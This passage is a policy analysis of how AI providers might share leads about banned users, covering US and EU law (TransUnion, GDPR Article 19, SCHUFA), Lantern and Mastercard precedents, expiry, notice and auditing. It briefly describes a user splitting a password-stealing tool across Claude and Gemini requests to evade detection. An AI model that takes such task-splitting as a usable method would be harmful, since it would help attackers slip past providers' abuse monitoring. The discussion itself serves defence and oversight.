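*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how a list of names can harm people who aren't on it. The credit agency TransUnion added an alert to people's credit reports if their first and last names matched a name on the Treasury's sanctions list. It didn't compare dates of birth or anything else. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had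 sent to other businesses had suffered enough harm to sue over the inaccurate alerts. A false entry on an AI company's internal list does much less damage than one its competitors can see.

### European data protection law

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to send a user's details to a competitor. The most likely basis is a "legitimate interest", such as preventing fraud, but the company would have to show that the sharing was necessary and that the user's rights did not outweigh that interest. Sending the card numbers behind a large network of fake accounts might pass this test, but sending the name of everyone who ever broke a usage policy almost certainly would not. A hashed email address is still personal data in the hands of a company that can match it to a customer, so these rules apply to hashed data too. If the record alleges a crime, the GDPR's stricter rules on criminal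 data also apply.

European law does more than American law to make corrections spread. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that corrects or deletes someone's data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the electrician proved he was not the arsonist, his provider would have to send the correction to every company it had sent the accusation to.

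A company that shares its judgments about users may also become responsible for what others do with them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency can itself be making an automated decision when it produces a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's software gave each banned user a danger score and Google relied heavily on those scores to close accounts, OpenAI might owe those users a human review, even though Google made the final decision.

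### Sharing leads instead of verdicts

Sharing signals is most valuable when no single company has enough information to act. A criminal with several accounts might ask Claude for one harmless-looking part of a program and Gemini for another, so that neither Anthropic nor Google sees that the parts make a tool for stealing passwords. Banks and social media companies have already faced a similar problem. In one Lantern case, Meta shared information about a network that was apparently selling child abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used that information to find 18 linked accounts. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been difficult to connect with abuse without Meta's signals.

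Sharing signals between companies would not catch everyone who comes back after a ban. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, and her second account was also with OpenAI.

A company that sends another company a lead about a user should describe what it saw. If OpenAI reported that "this account tried 400 times to write password-stealing code between June 3 and June 9," Google could look for similar activity in its own logs. With only "banned for cyber abuse," Google would have little to go on except OpenAI's judgment. As with any other outside report, Google would ban the user only for misuse it found itself. If it found none within 30 days, it would delete the lead.

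How widely a provider shares a lead should depend on what it contains. Providers can share a jailbreak with every other provider, because no user loses an account when it is fixed, but they should share a name only with a company that has a particular reason to need it. Lantern already restricts information about offenders who are minors to the company directly concerned, and AI providers could do the same for anyone they name.

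Leads should also expire, some of them quickly. An IP address may belong to someone else next month, so 30 days is probably long enough. A payment card remains a useful lead until the bank replaces it. Mastercard's five-year period would be very long for a 17-year-old who once tried to write malware, and a provider that still thinks he is dangerous after a year should have to produce newer evidence.

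People can only correct a record if they know who made it. Mastercard's rules require banks to tell a listed merchant which bank listed it and why, although Stripe says it doesn't disclose information from the database to its users. An AI scheme should require the company that closes an account to say that a lead from another provider prompted the review. If saying so would expose a victim or an investigation, an independent reviewer could check the record instead. Every company that received the lead should be told of a successful correction, and any that acted on the lead should review their decisions.

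An outside auditor would have to test whether companies followed these rules. It could check a random sample of matches to see whether each identified the right person and whether the original evidence supported the allegation. None of the older schemes appears to publish an error rate of this kind.

The auditor should also measure what happens after a company receives a lead. If Google closed 98 per cent of the accounts that OpenAI flagged, the leads might be very good. But if it closed most of them within a minute of receiving the lead, nobody at Google could have read the conversations, and the two companies would in effect be running a shared ban list.
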